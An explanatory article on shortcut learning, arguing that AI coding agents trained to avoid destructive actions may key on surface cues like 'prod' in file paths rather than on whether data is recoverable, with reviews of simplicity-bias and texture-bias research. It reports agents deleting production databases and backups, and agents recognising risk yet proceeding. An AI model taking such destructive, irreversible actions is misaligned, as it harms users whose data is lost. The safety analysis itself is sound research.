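# Shortcut learning as a model of how AI agents learn to recognize destructive actions

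## Hazards, hazard cues and shortcuts

Shortcut learning is a common failure of machine learning in which a trained system relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data, rather than on what makes the answer right. Researchers have studied it mostly in programs that label images or text, but it could also affect AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that adaptively performs complex tasks, uses tools and interacts with its environment, with little or no human oversight. Many agents now run commands on real computers, so developers train them to avoid destructive actions, meaning those that delete, overwrite or corrupt something of value and that nobody can easily undo. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, lists typical examples, including recursive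 deletion, dropping a database table and overwriting a file that has no backup.

### One training set, two rules

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model, which means training it further for a particular use, on 1,000 tasks in a computer terminal. In 300 of them, the obvious way to finish the job involves a deletion that would permanently destroy something. These 300 are hazards, situations in which an available action would in fact be destructive. (Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any event or activity that could cause harm.) In the other 700 tasks, the deletion is harmless because the files are temporary or a backup exists.

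The developer uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The agent earns a point for taking care in a hazard, for example by asking the user first, and a point for proceeding with the task when there is no hazard. All 300 hazards happen to have the word "prod" in the file path, and none of the 700 safe tasks does. "Prod" is short for "production", the live system that customers depend on. The word is therefore a hazard cue, a surface feature that correlates with hazards in training.

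The developer wants the agent to learn the consequence rule, which is to be careful when an action would destroy something that nobody can recover. But the agent could instead learn the cue rule, which is to be careful when the path contains "prod". An agent following either rule takes care in the same 300 tasks, proceeds in the other 700 and earns all 1,000 points. Because the two agents behave identically, any method of scoring their behaviour would give them the same score. Making the penalty for lost data ten times larger would not help, and neither would adding 10,000 tasks of the same kind. The rules could be distinguished only by tasks that have a hazard without "prod" in the path, or "prod" without a hazard, and a few such tasks would produce only a small difference in score. If the developer added ten hazards without the word, an agent following the cue rule would still score 1,000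 out of 1,010, or 99%.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They found that such models behaved quite differently under stress tests in medical imaging, language processing and several other fields, even when the training runs differed only in their random seed. On their account, which of these models the process returns is arbitrary. With the two rules here, training may well favor the worse one, which relies on a word in the path. Trained networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the answer (simplicity bias), and a word in a path is simpler than the state of a backup.

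Now the developer releases the agent, and it meets 100 tasks in workplaces where people name things less tidily.

| | Hazard | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| "prod" in the path | 20 tasks: the cue rule is rightly careful | 30 tasks: false alarms |
| No "prod" in the path | 10 tasks: misses | 40 tasks: the cue rule rightly proceeds |

The cue rule misses 10 of the 30 hazards (33%) and raises false alarms in 30 of the 70 safe tasks (43%). It gets 60 of the 100 tasks right, while the consequence rule would still get all 100. The overall score is a poor guide, because an agent that never took care would get 70 right and destroy data 30 times. Misses and false alarms need separate counts, because a false alarm usually takes a minute of somebody's time and a miss can destroy a database.

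These numbers are invented, but real events have fallen into both cells where the cue rule errs. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported that an agent doing a routine job in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of a live system, deleted a storage volume holding the production database and its backups. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which two coding agents issued DROP TABLE commands against production systems, but the targets were scratch tables that the developer had just made and meant to rebuild, so nothing of value was lost. These cases don't show what rule the agents were following, but they do show that the cue word and the danger don't always occur together in practice.

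The training set is also artificial, since real data would rarely be so clean, but experimenters do build sets like it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered a collection of restaurant reviews until every positive review mentioned "ambiance" and no negative one did. That left 4,038 training examples, plus 4,279 counterexamples for testing. A model trained on the filtered reviews learns to predict a positive review whenever "ambiance" appears.

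### Which rules count as shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the usual reference for the idea. It sorts decision rules by how far each one works beyond the training data, and this scheme fits the terminal tasks well.

Most conceivable rules fail even in training. "Be careful whenever the path contains a slash" would make the agent careful in nearly every task and earn it about 300 points. Other rules work only on the training tasks. For instance, the agent might memorise the 300 dangerous file names, earn full marks, and then miss every hazard in new tasks with different file names. Developers routinely check for this problem, called overfitting, by setting aside some tasks at random, training on the rest, and testing on the ones they set aside.

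The cue rule passes that check. Random splitting puts the same pattern into the training and test tasks, so "prod" marks the danger in both. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on training data and on new data of the same kind but fails on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution works on all three. Unlike an overfitted rule, a shortcut does generalise, but in an unintended way, and a high score on held-out tasks does not reveal this.

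In a toy demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit those pictures: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects around, so it had learned position. They note that a convolutional network, a design that treats all parts of an image alike, could not have taken this shortcut. Shortcut opportunities therefore depend on the learner as well as the data.

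Their other examples come from outside computing. Rats once seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, despite having poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. (The story comes from a psychologist's personal recollection, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence.) The student example is invented. Alice immerses herself in the history of Hannibal, while Bob learns the textbook by rote the night before the exam. When the exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had, Bob does better. Educational researchers call Bob's approach surface learning, and Geirhos and colleagues cite work finding that it helps on typical multiple-choice tests. An essay question would reveal how little he understands. In both stories the test measured something other than the ability the examiner cared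 about, and nobody could tell this from the score.

Adapting a rule from animal psychology, they conclude from this that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its behaviour equally well. If an agent stops to ask before deleting a folder named "prod-db", that alone does not show whether it understands what is recoverable. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, distinguishes the correlations in a data set from those a trained model uses, which may be only a few of them. In the 1,000 tasks, "prod" marks every hazard, but the agent may or may not rely on the word. Finding out takes a test such as a minimal pair, two cases that differ in only one respect, for example the same command with and without "prod".

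Unlike the networks in these examples, an agent can gather more information before it acts. The star-and-moon network had to answer from the picture it was given, whereas an agent can list the backups or count the rows in a table before it deletes anything. By taking a few extra steps, it can therefore apply the consequence rule in many cases where the first screen of text doesn't give it enough information.

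### Good evidence, used alone

The link between "prod" and danger is what researchers call a spurious correlation. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes the intuition behind this term as features that are useful in the training data but unreliable in general. "Prod" still gives some information about risk in deployment, where 20 of the 50 tasks with it in the path are hazards (40%), compared with 10 of the 50 without it (20%). Somebody who knew nothing else about a task would be right to slow down on seeing the word. But in training the two figures were 100% and 0%, so an agent that learned to treat tasks without "prod" as safe ignores a 20% risk in deployment.

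*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) classifies features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the right answer would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a case that lacks it would produce the answer in question. In film reviews, the name "Spielberg" may accompany praise, but it is low on both measures, and swapping in another director's name doesn't change the review's verdict. The word "not" is high on necessity, because nobody can judge the sentence without it, but low on sufficiency, because it doesn't settle the verdict alone. Relying on a feature like "not" is a fault only when the model ignores the other information it needs.

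Some hazard cues only correlate with danger, while others contribute to it. The word "prod" in a directory name is the first sort, like "Spielberg". Live systems tend to have both that name and irreplaceable data, but renaming the directory "blue" doesn't make its contents any easier to recover. The command rm -rf, which deletes a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation, is more like "not". Replacing it with a command that only lists files usually removes the danger, yet many rm -rf commands delete only disposable temporary files. A minimal pair that adds or removes "prod" is therefore a fair test of over-reliance, provided the agent can see what is at stake. To test over-reliance on rm -rf, the tester has to keep the command and change the target, because even a good agent should change its behaviour when the command is added or removed.

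How much the agent should rely on the label depends on what else it can find out. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition that splits the input into a core feature and a spurious one. During training, the spurious feature provides information about the answer that the core feature lacks, but in deployment it does not. If the agent can establish for certain whether the data are recoverable, the label "prod" adds no information even in training, so the 1,000 tasks don't strictly meet the definition. They are a case of underspecification, in which a good rule was available but the reward gave the agent no reason to prefer it.

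The situation is worse if the agent cannot check. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin cancer diagnosis program that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photographs didn't show, in which case the best possible predictor on those photographs had to use the ink, even though there would be no ink in deployment. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result, that for a class of regression models, relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data like the training data. An agent that cannot inspect backups during training is in the same position as the skin cancer program, and a training process that works as designed will teach it to rely on the label. Real training tasks probably include both cases where the agent can check and cases where it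 can't, since checking is often possible but slow.

### Failures that look alike

An agent that destroys an unmarked database may have failed to recognise the hazard because it relied on the cue rule. But it may also have recognised the hazard and gone ahead, or tried to act safely and lacked the skill, for instance by making a backup that turned out to be empty. Shortcut learning about hazards predicts failures of recognition. It explains little about the other two kinds of failure, and training on better-chosen hazards might not reduce them.

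The evidence is fairly clear that a model can recognize a risk and still fail to avoid it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned 328 risky episodes into three tests. The models called an episode risky more than 98% of the time when asked about an abstract description of it, and in 60% to 88% of cases when shown the full record of what the agent had done. When placed in the same episode just before the risky step, they acted completely safely in only 5% to 26% of cases. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3, so the figures are dated. The design also exaggerates the gap somewhat, because every item was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly on the questions, and because the researchers picked episodes in which agents had already gone wrong.

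Later tests grade an agent's recognition of a hazard and its action separately in the same run. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave agents add-on packages containing hidden risks, and put "unaware risky execution" and "aware but still executes" in separate categories. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) scored the written reasoning of 20 models separately from their actions. Unsafe actions most often followed reasoning that treated the request as routine, which is the pattern a cue rule would produce. But one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, still acted unsafely in about half the cases where its reasoning had spelled out the harm that would follow. The recognition grades are less reliable than the action grades, because human annotators agreed on them in 64% of samples, against 89% for the safety of the action, and because an agent may recognize a danger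 without writing it down.

Lack of skill can also make an agent look safe. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested phone-operating agents at 700 risky moments and counted safe actions, unsafe actions and failures to do anything useful. AutoGLM 9B avoided harm in 90.5% of the cases they analysed, but this included only 19.0% in which it chose the safe action and 71.5% in which it did something irrelevant, such as tapping elsewhere on the screen. When the researchers withheld screenshots from a set of stronger models, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% because the models could no longer find the dangerous button.

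Minimal pairs help distinguish these cases. A clumsy agent should do about as much damage with "prod" in the path as without it, whereas an agent following the cue rule will do far more damage without it. An agent that recognises a hazard and proceeds anyway is harder to identify, because the word might be just enough to make it cautious. Its results would then resemble those of an agent that had never noticed the unmarked hazards.

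## Theories of why a learner prefers the simpler cue

When two rules earn the same reward, simplicity bias may determine which one an agent learns. Most research on this bias concerns small networks that classify points or pictures, which are very different from agents that delete files. The research still offers fairly definite predictions about when a learner will rely on a cue like "prod" and how much contrary evidence it would take to change that.

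### Networks that used only the simple feature

Testing this idea requires a definition of "simple". In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) count the straight pieces a classifier needs in its boundary between two classes, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature. The classifier needs one piece if one class has only positive values of the feature and the other only negative values, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

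They then built data sets in which a simple feature and some complex ones each predict the label perfectly. One set had 50 features: a simple one, where the two labels fell on opposite sides, and 49 complex ones, where the labels alternated across five bands. Another had 50,000 training pictures, each joining a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection to a photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so a network could learn the label from either the digit or the vehicle.

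To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature among the test examples, which broke its link with the label, and left everything else unchanged. This is roughly a minimal pair applied to a whole test set. Performance falls to chance if the network relied on the shuffled feature and stays the same if the network did not use it. In every design they tried, shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex features together had no effect, even on the network's confidence in its answers. The result was the same with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. On the pictures, the networks used the digit and did not use the vehicle.

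These networks could learn the complex features. Networks trained without the simple feature, on the same number of artificial examples, reached 100% accuracy, and an image network called GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the vehicles alone. An agent might likewise be capable of learning to check for backups but fail to learn it because a simpler cue, the word "prod", was available.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, on one very specific data set. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to a broad class of data in which the features are independent of each other once the label is known. If exactly one feature separates the classes with a straight boundary, then under some technical conditions a very wide network ends up depending on that feature alone, even if many others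 could also separate them. The proof covers only one hidden layer because theorists lack a comparable account of how deeper networks train. Language models have dozens of layers, and the features of a dangerous task are hardly independent, so the theorems support predictions about agents only by analogy.

The bias can persist even when the simple feature is the worse predictor. Shah and colleagues blurred the simple feature so that it could predict the right answer at most 95% of the time, and left the complex features fully predictive. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95% of test examples right. An extensive search over training settings did not improve this. The networks' accuracy on the training examples was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions. If agents behave the same way, an agent trained on a few exceptions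 to the "prod" pattern might learn only those exceptions.

Networks don't always ignore the complex feature. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) tested a case where the simple feature only partly determines the label. Each training picture paired a digit with a photograph, and the label named the photograph. A 1 always appeared with a car or a cat, and the other digit with a truck or a dog, so the digit narrowed the four possible labels to two. Du then tested the network on every combination of digit and photograph. It labelled 99.73% of the pictures containing a 1 as a car or a cat, and when the photograph beside the 1 showed a dog, it nearly always answered "cat". The network had used the digit to narrow the options and the photograph to choose between the remaining two. Its overall accuracy was 49%, against 88% for a network trained on the photographs without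 digits.

This suggests that an agent could learn a rule partway between the cue rule and the consequence rule. Suppose every hazard in training has "prod" in the path, but many tasks with "prod" are safe. The agent then has to learn to check the backups, and if it followed Du's pattern, it would check them only when it saw "prod". It would pass any test that varied the state of the backup inside "prod" folders but miss every hazard without "prod" in its path. Du warns that such a strict hierarchy may be hard to observe outside synthetic data.

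### Predictivity and availability

Counting straight pieces can measure the simplicity of artificial features, but not of a word in a file path. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general distinction between a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

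The researchers varied a feature's predictiveness and its availability separately. Each artificial example had a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was right no more often. The researchers controlled availability mainly by making one feature larger in the input than the other. Because the features were correlated, even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut to some extent, so they compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that classifier's. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive. For example, a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the amplitude of the core feature produced a clear bias. Linear models showed almost no bias, networks with one hidden layer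 showed some, and deeper networks showed more.

Hermann and colleagues also derive a formula for how availability and predictivity trade off in a wide network with one hidden layer. In their approximation, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a* × *μ*, where *a* is availability and *μ* is a number that rises with predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less reliable feature if that feature is at least about a quarter more available.

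They also tested networks on more realistic pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. As they made the background more predictive of the label in training, accuracy on land birds over water and water birds over land fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, blanking out parts of the background or removing the background's colour made the networks rely more on the bird.

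For an agent, "prod" is a highly available feature because it appears in the path as the same few characters each time. The state of a backup isn't in the input until the agent runs a command to check it. This gap in availability is probably larger than the one between a bird and its background, since an image network receives both in its input. But developers can change a feature's availability. If a tool printed the state of the backup next to every proposed deletion, the agent might rely on it more, even with the same training tasks and rewards. This prediction extrapolates from results on bird images, but it would be easy to test.

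### Gradient starvation

These experiments show which feature the learner comes to rely on, but not why the other feature doesn't catch up later in training. One explanation is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea into a broader theory.

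Training changes a network's weights in response to its errors. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the push from each example is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives to the right answer. With two classes, that probability starts at about 0.5, and so does the push. If the network then picks up the simpler cue and becomes 99% sure of the right answer, the push falls to 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was. The network has to learn every other feature of that example from the same push, so a slower feature that would also have predicted the answer "starves" because the faster one has already removed most of the error.

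Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified case, with two classes, two slightly entangled features and a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights. If the stronger feature is made even stronger, the trained network responds less to the weaker one. They illustrate this with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so it has nothing left to learn chess from. In their view, the problem is that the network never learns to play, and learning the arrows is harmless in itself.

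Their experiments support this view. In one, the network had to say whether a handwritten digit was below five. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. The researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. The researchers then added a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming too sure of any answer, so that some error always remains to learn from. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without colour. The penalised network had still learned the colour, since it did as badly as the ordinary one on blank coloured images, but it had learned the shapes as well. The figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test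 images to tune the penalty, as they did with the rival methods.

An agent like this penalised network would be desirable because it would both slow down on seeing "prod" and check what was at stake. The theory suggests that ordinary training does not produce such an agent, because one that gets every training example right using the cue has almost no error left to learn from. (Reward-based training has its own version of this problem, discussed below with safety-trained language models.) Starvation can also be harmless or even useful when the cue remains reliable after training, because ignoring weaker features then protects the network from overfitting.

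### Counting bits

Starvation gives a reason for a network to keep relying on the cue, but doesn't predict how many exceptions would make it stop. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to calculate that number. Its theory treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data, measured in bits.

Suppose a colleague has the *N* training tasks and needs the right answer to each. One way to send the answers is to send a rule, then the extra information needed to recover each answer from it. Stating the rule takes *L* bits. If the rule gives the right answer probability *p*, sending that answer takes another −log₂ *p* bits, which is zero bits at a probability of 100%, one bit at 50%, and 6.6 bits at 1%. The length of the full message is *L* plus the bits needed for all *N* answers.

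Part of the cost per answer comes from randomness that no rule could predict. That part is the same for every rule, so it cannot affect the choice between them. The rest is the excess, *D*, which the learner pays because its rule falls short of the best possible prediction. What remains to minimise is

total cost = *L* + *N* × *D*

The total counts *L* once and *D* once for every example. With little data, *L* makes up most of the total, so a short, inaccurate rule minimizes it. As the number of examples grows, *D* accounts for more of the total, and a longer rule gives a lower total if it predicts better.

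Marty and colleagues measure *L* in practice by training networks on data in which only one feature is informative and adding up the excess errors the networks make before learning that feature. By this definition, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

Their tests again used coloured digits. In the basic version, colour gave the right answer 75% of the time and shape always did. Networks trained on small samples relied on colour, while those trained on larger samples relied on shape. The change came at about the sample size the theory predicted. Encouragingly, more data removes the shortcut in this regime.

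In another version, more data had the opposite effect. Shape gave the right answer only 85% of the time, and the images came from two sources in which the colours had opposite meanings, so colour alone was useless. Each image also carried one of 50 watermark patterns specific to its source. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify an image's source, interpret the colour correctly and get every answer right. The networks relied on shape at moderate sample sizes but switched to the watermarks at large ones, even though the watermarks would be useless on images from other sources.

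Suppose an agent trains in 50 simulated companies, where checking a backup is not fully reliable because some of the listed backups are empty. With enough episodes, the agent could learn to recognise each company by its server names and remember which ones had working backups. It would do better in training than an agent that checked, but what it had learned would be useless at a real company. If checks were always accurate, memorising companies would have no advantage over checking.

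Across all the versions they tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is a strong result, but the theory predicted only how features compete, given how quickly a network learns each one alone. The researchers measured those learning speeds on networks of the same kind. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and they moved gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. Marty and colleagues add that real tasks tend to have many overlapping, partly predictive features, which the theory doesn't yet handle.

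### How many exceptions are enough

The formula allows a rough calculation for the agent, using purely illustrative numbers. Suppose the cue rule takes 20 bits to state and the consequence rule takes 500, because the latter involves backups, copies, version histories and so on. Suppose also that the consequence rule is always right, but that a share *e* of the tasks with "prod" are safe and the same share of the tasks without it are hazards, so the cue is wrong in a share *e* of episodes.

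The best a learner can do with the cue alone is to trust it with probability 1 − *e*. Its excess cost per episode is then the binary entropy of *e*,

*h*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

The total description length is 20 + *N* × *h*(*e*) for the cue rule and 500 for the consequence rule. The two lengths are equal when *N* = 480 / *h*(*e*).

| Cue wrong in | Excess bits per episode | Episodes before the switch | Exceptions among them |
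|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of episodes | 0.469 | about 1,020 | about 102 |
| 1% | 0.081 | about 5,900 | about 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | about 42,000 | about 42 |
| 0% | 0 | never | none |

The number of episodes varies far more between the rows than the number of exceptions does. A developer who wanted the agent to stop relying on the cue would do better to collect a hundred exceptions than thousands of ordinary episodes. By the same arithmetic, adding ten unmarked hazards to the 1,000 tasks described earlier would offset only about 76 of the 480 bits that the cue rule saves.

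The theory's clearest prediction, shown in the bottom row, is that more data of the same kind doesn't help when the cue is perfect, because the cue rule stays 480 bits shorter. Making the tasks longer or more realistic doesn't help either, as long as every hazard keeps its label and no safe task gains one.

When there are exceptions, the calculation may still underestimate how many episodes a learner needs before it switches to the consequence rule. The quantity *N* × *h*(*e*) is close to the length of a list saying which episodes were exceptions, so the formula in effect compares learning the consequence rule with keeping the cue and memorising the list. But a learner may find an option with a shorter total description than either. If most of the unmarked hazards have "live" in the path, a rule with two keywords might take 40 bits to describe and be wrong in 0.1% of episodes instead of 1%.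 The switch would then come after about 40,000 episodes instead of 5,900. An agent could keep adding keywords for a long time before it learned the consequence rule.

The networks that stayed with a blurred feature may not contradict this account, even though perfect features were available to them. The extra bits from relying on the blurred feature should eventually have forced a switch, but the networks may have had too little data for that. In that data set the simple feature was uninformative for 10% of examples and perfect for the others, so relying on it took 0.1 extra bits per example. Learning a complex feature, as Marty and colleagues measure it, can take nearly one bit for every example that a network needs to see before it picks up the feature. The switch might therefore require up to ten times as much data as learning the complex feature alone, and Shah and colleagues established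 only that they had enough data to learn the complex feature alone.

### What pretraining makes cheap

The figure of 500 bits is for a learner that starts from nothing, as most of the networks above did. A language model is first pretrained to predict a vast amount of text, including many accounts of people losing data, so it probably has some representation of irreversible loss before anyone trains it as an agent. Marty and colleagues point out that pretraining should make complex rules shorter to state, since the model already contains much of the information they require.

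Pretraining could change this result. Suppose it reduces the description length of the consequence rule from 500 bits to 30. The agent would then switch to that rule after about 124 episodes if the cue is wrong 1% of the time, and after about 21 if it is wrong 10% of the time. Below 20 bits, the consequence rule would be shorter than the cue rule, and the agent should learn it even from data in which the cue is perfect. The "never" in the table therefore applies only when the cue rule is the shorter of the two.

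*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) gives direct evidence that language models can favor the feature that is easier to detect. The models had to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and in the training data the grammatical ones also had a superficial property, such as containing a negative word. The researchers estimated how many bits each model needed to detect each feature, using a method from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), and counted a feature as easier to detect if it needed fewer bits. They then varied the share of counterexamples from zero to 50%. The easier the grammatical feature was to detect relative to the superficial one, the fewer counterexamples a model needed to learn it, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the grammatical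 feature was the easier of the two, models learned it without any counterexamples. The researchers note that they haven't shown that the difference in ease of detection causes the difference in learning.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning, which is closer to how developers train agents. They rewarded GPT-2, a small language model, for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had a target feature and negatively if it didn't. In one task the target was a rating above six out of ten, and the word "review" appeared with it in training. Again, the model was more likely to learn the target if pretraining had made it easy to detect. In three tasks with progressively harder targets, the model needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% and 50% of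 the training prompts to learn the target.

All the counterexamples in that experiment had the superficial feature without the target, which corresponds to a safe task with "prod" in the path. The model never saw the target alone in training, and for most of the tasks, adding counterexamples did not teach it to respond correctly to such prompts. If this carries over to agents, training away false alarms would not necessarily reduce misses, and a developer would also need training data with destructive actions that lack the superficial feature. In the task with the hardest target, a high share of counterexamples led the model to write negative text whatever the prompt said, which corresponds to an agent that goes ahead with every deletion.

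A model can also have a concept without preferring to use it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then trained each model to classify sentences, using data that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. For example, the main verb might end in "-ing" in exactly those sentences where "the" came before "a". Models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical rule when it was the only one available, but they used the superficial rule when both fitted. Only the public version showed a preference for the grammatical rule fairly often.

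Current language models have read far more than 30 billion words, so the bottom row of the table is probably too pessimistic for at least some of them. But a verb's ending is visible in the sentence, whereas an agent has to look for a backup, and knowing what irreversible loss is doesn't give it the habit of looking. Pretraining probably makes the cue easier to learn too, since people who write about production systems often urge caution when they do. And in the bird experiments, Hermann and colleagues found that image networks with pretraining also over-relied on the background. The method that Lovering and colleagues used could give at least a rough estimate, before any agent training began, of which rule is easier for a given model to learn.

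### Bits are not damage

Another limitation of the description-length account, which pretraining doesn't affect, is that it treats false alarms and misses equally. At an error rate of 1%, each exception of either kind adds 6.6 bits to the cue rule's description. After 5,000 episodes, the cue rule would still have the shorter total description, even though about 25 of those episodes would be misses if half of them had the cue. If the training data contain some unmarked hazards, a developer can partly correct for this by giving misses more weight, so that the learner abandons the cue after fewer episodes.

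## Experiments on image and language classifiers

Most of the data sets in the theoretical work were artificial, so the researchers knew every feature that could predict the answer. Nobody knows all such features in photographs or ordinary sentences, so a shortcut can easily go unnoticed. In their review of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token on the scan, and could guess fairly well from how common pneumonia was there. Around 2018, researchers began to search for such shortcuts deliberately, using methods that would also work for shortcuts in recognising hazards.

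### Cats with elephant skin

Several of the same researchers had earlier tested which cues image networks use to recognise objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues first showed people and networks silhouettes and outlines. The networks did much worse than the people, but this was hard to interpret because networks tend to do badly on pictures that differ from their training data. The researchers therefore used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make fairly natural-looking pictures with two conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin.

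They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images across 16 categories. They used only source pictures that all four tested networks had classified correctly, so each network could recognise both cues when they appeared separately. They told the human participants that there was no right answer.

When people named one of the two categories in the picture, they named the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, named the shape 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, which were common among both people and networks.

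The researchers then repainted every ImageNet training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It was also more robust to almost every distortion they tried except blurring, although none of the distortions appeared in its training data. So the architecture could learn to use shape, but texture was largely sufficient for labeling ordinary photographs. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10% of stylized ones.

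An equivalent test for an agent would put the hazard cue and the consequence in conflict. A folder named "prod" might have a working backup, while one named "scratch" might hold the only copy of a customer's records. The tester should first check that the agent can read the backup listing when asked, as Geirhos and colleagues checked that the networks could recognize both source pictures. The agent test has the advantage of a correct answer, since the deleted data either can or cannot be recovered, whereas a picture of a cat with elephant skin has no correct label.

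### Where the preference came from

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) examined whether the preference for texture came from the networks or from their training. Networks trained on conflict images with the shape as the label learned to classify by shape without much trouble. In the fairest comparison, which used large letters built from small copies of another letter, networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

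A good part of the preference for texture came from the random crops on which developers usually train image networks. These can be as small as 8% of the picture, and a crop that small may show a dog's fur but not its outline. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's share of shape choices from 19.5% to 28.4%. Randomly distorting the colours, blurring, adding noise and using larger crops raised it to 48.7%, and stronger distortion with longer training raised it to 62.2%. But accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, since texture is useful for classifying them.

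Agent developers could make the same kind of mistake. If a training system cuts off long command output to save memory, it might regularly remove the line that lists the backups and keep the path at the top. The agent would then learn from data that left out the consequence, even though the original environment had shown it.

Hermann and colleagues also found that a network's later layers contained more information about shape than its answers reflected. So evidence that an agent internally represents whether data are recoverable would not show that it follows the consequence rule.

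### Was it texture at all?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three problems with the cue-conflict experiment. The borrowed textures kept some of the colour and local shape of the objects they came from. They filled the background as well as the object, so they took up more of the picture. The people in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

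Burgert and colleagues removed one feature at a time from ordinary pictures and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter, and disrupted shape by cutting the picture into squares and shuffling them. A 3-by-3 grid mainly breaks up the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid breaks up local parts as well. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after the smoothing and 83% after the 3-by-3 shuffle, but only 28% after the 6-by-6 shuffle. People kept 98%, 97% and 76%, respectively. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relied mainly on local shape.

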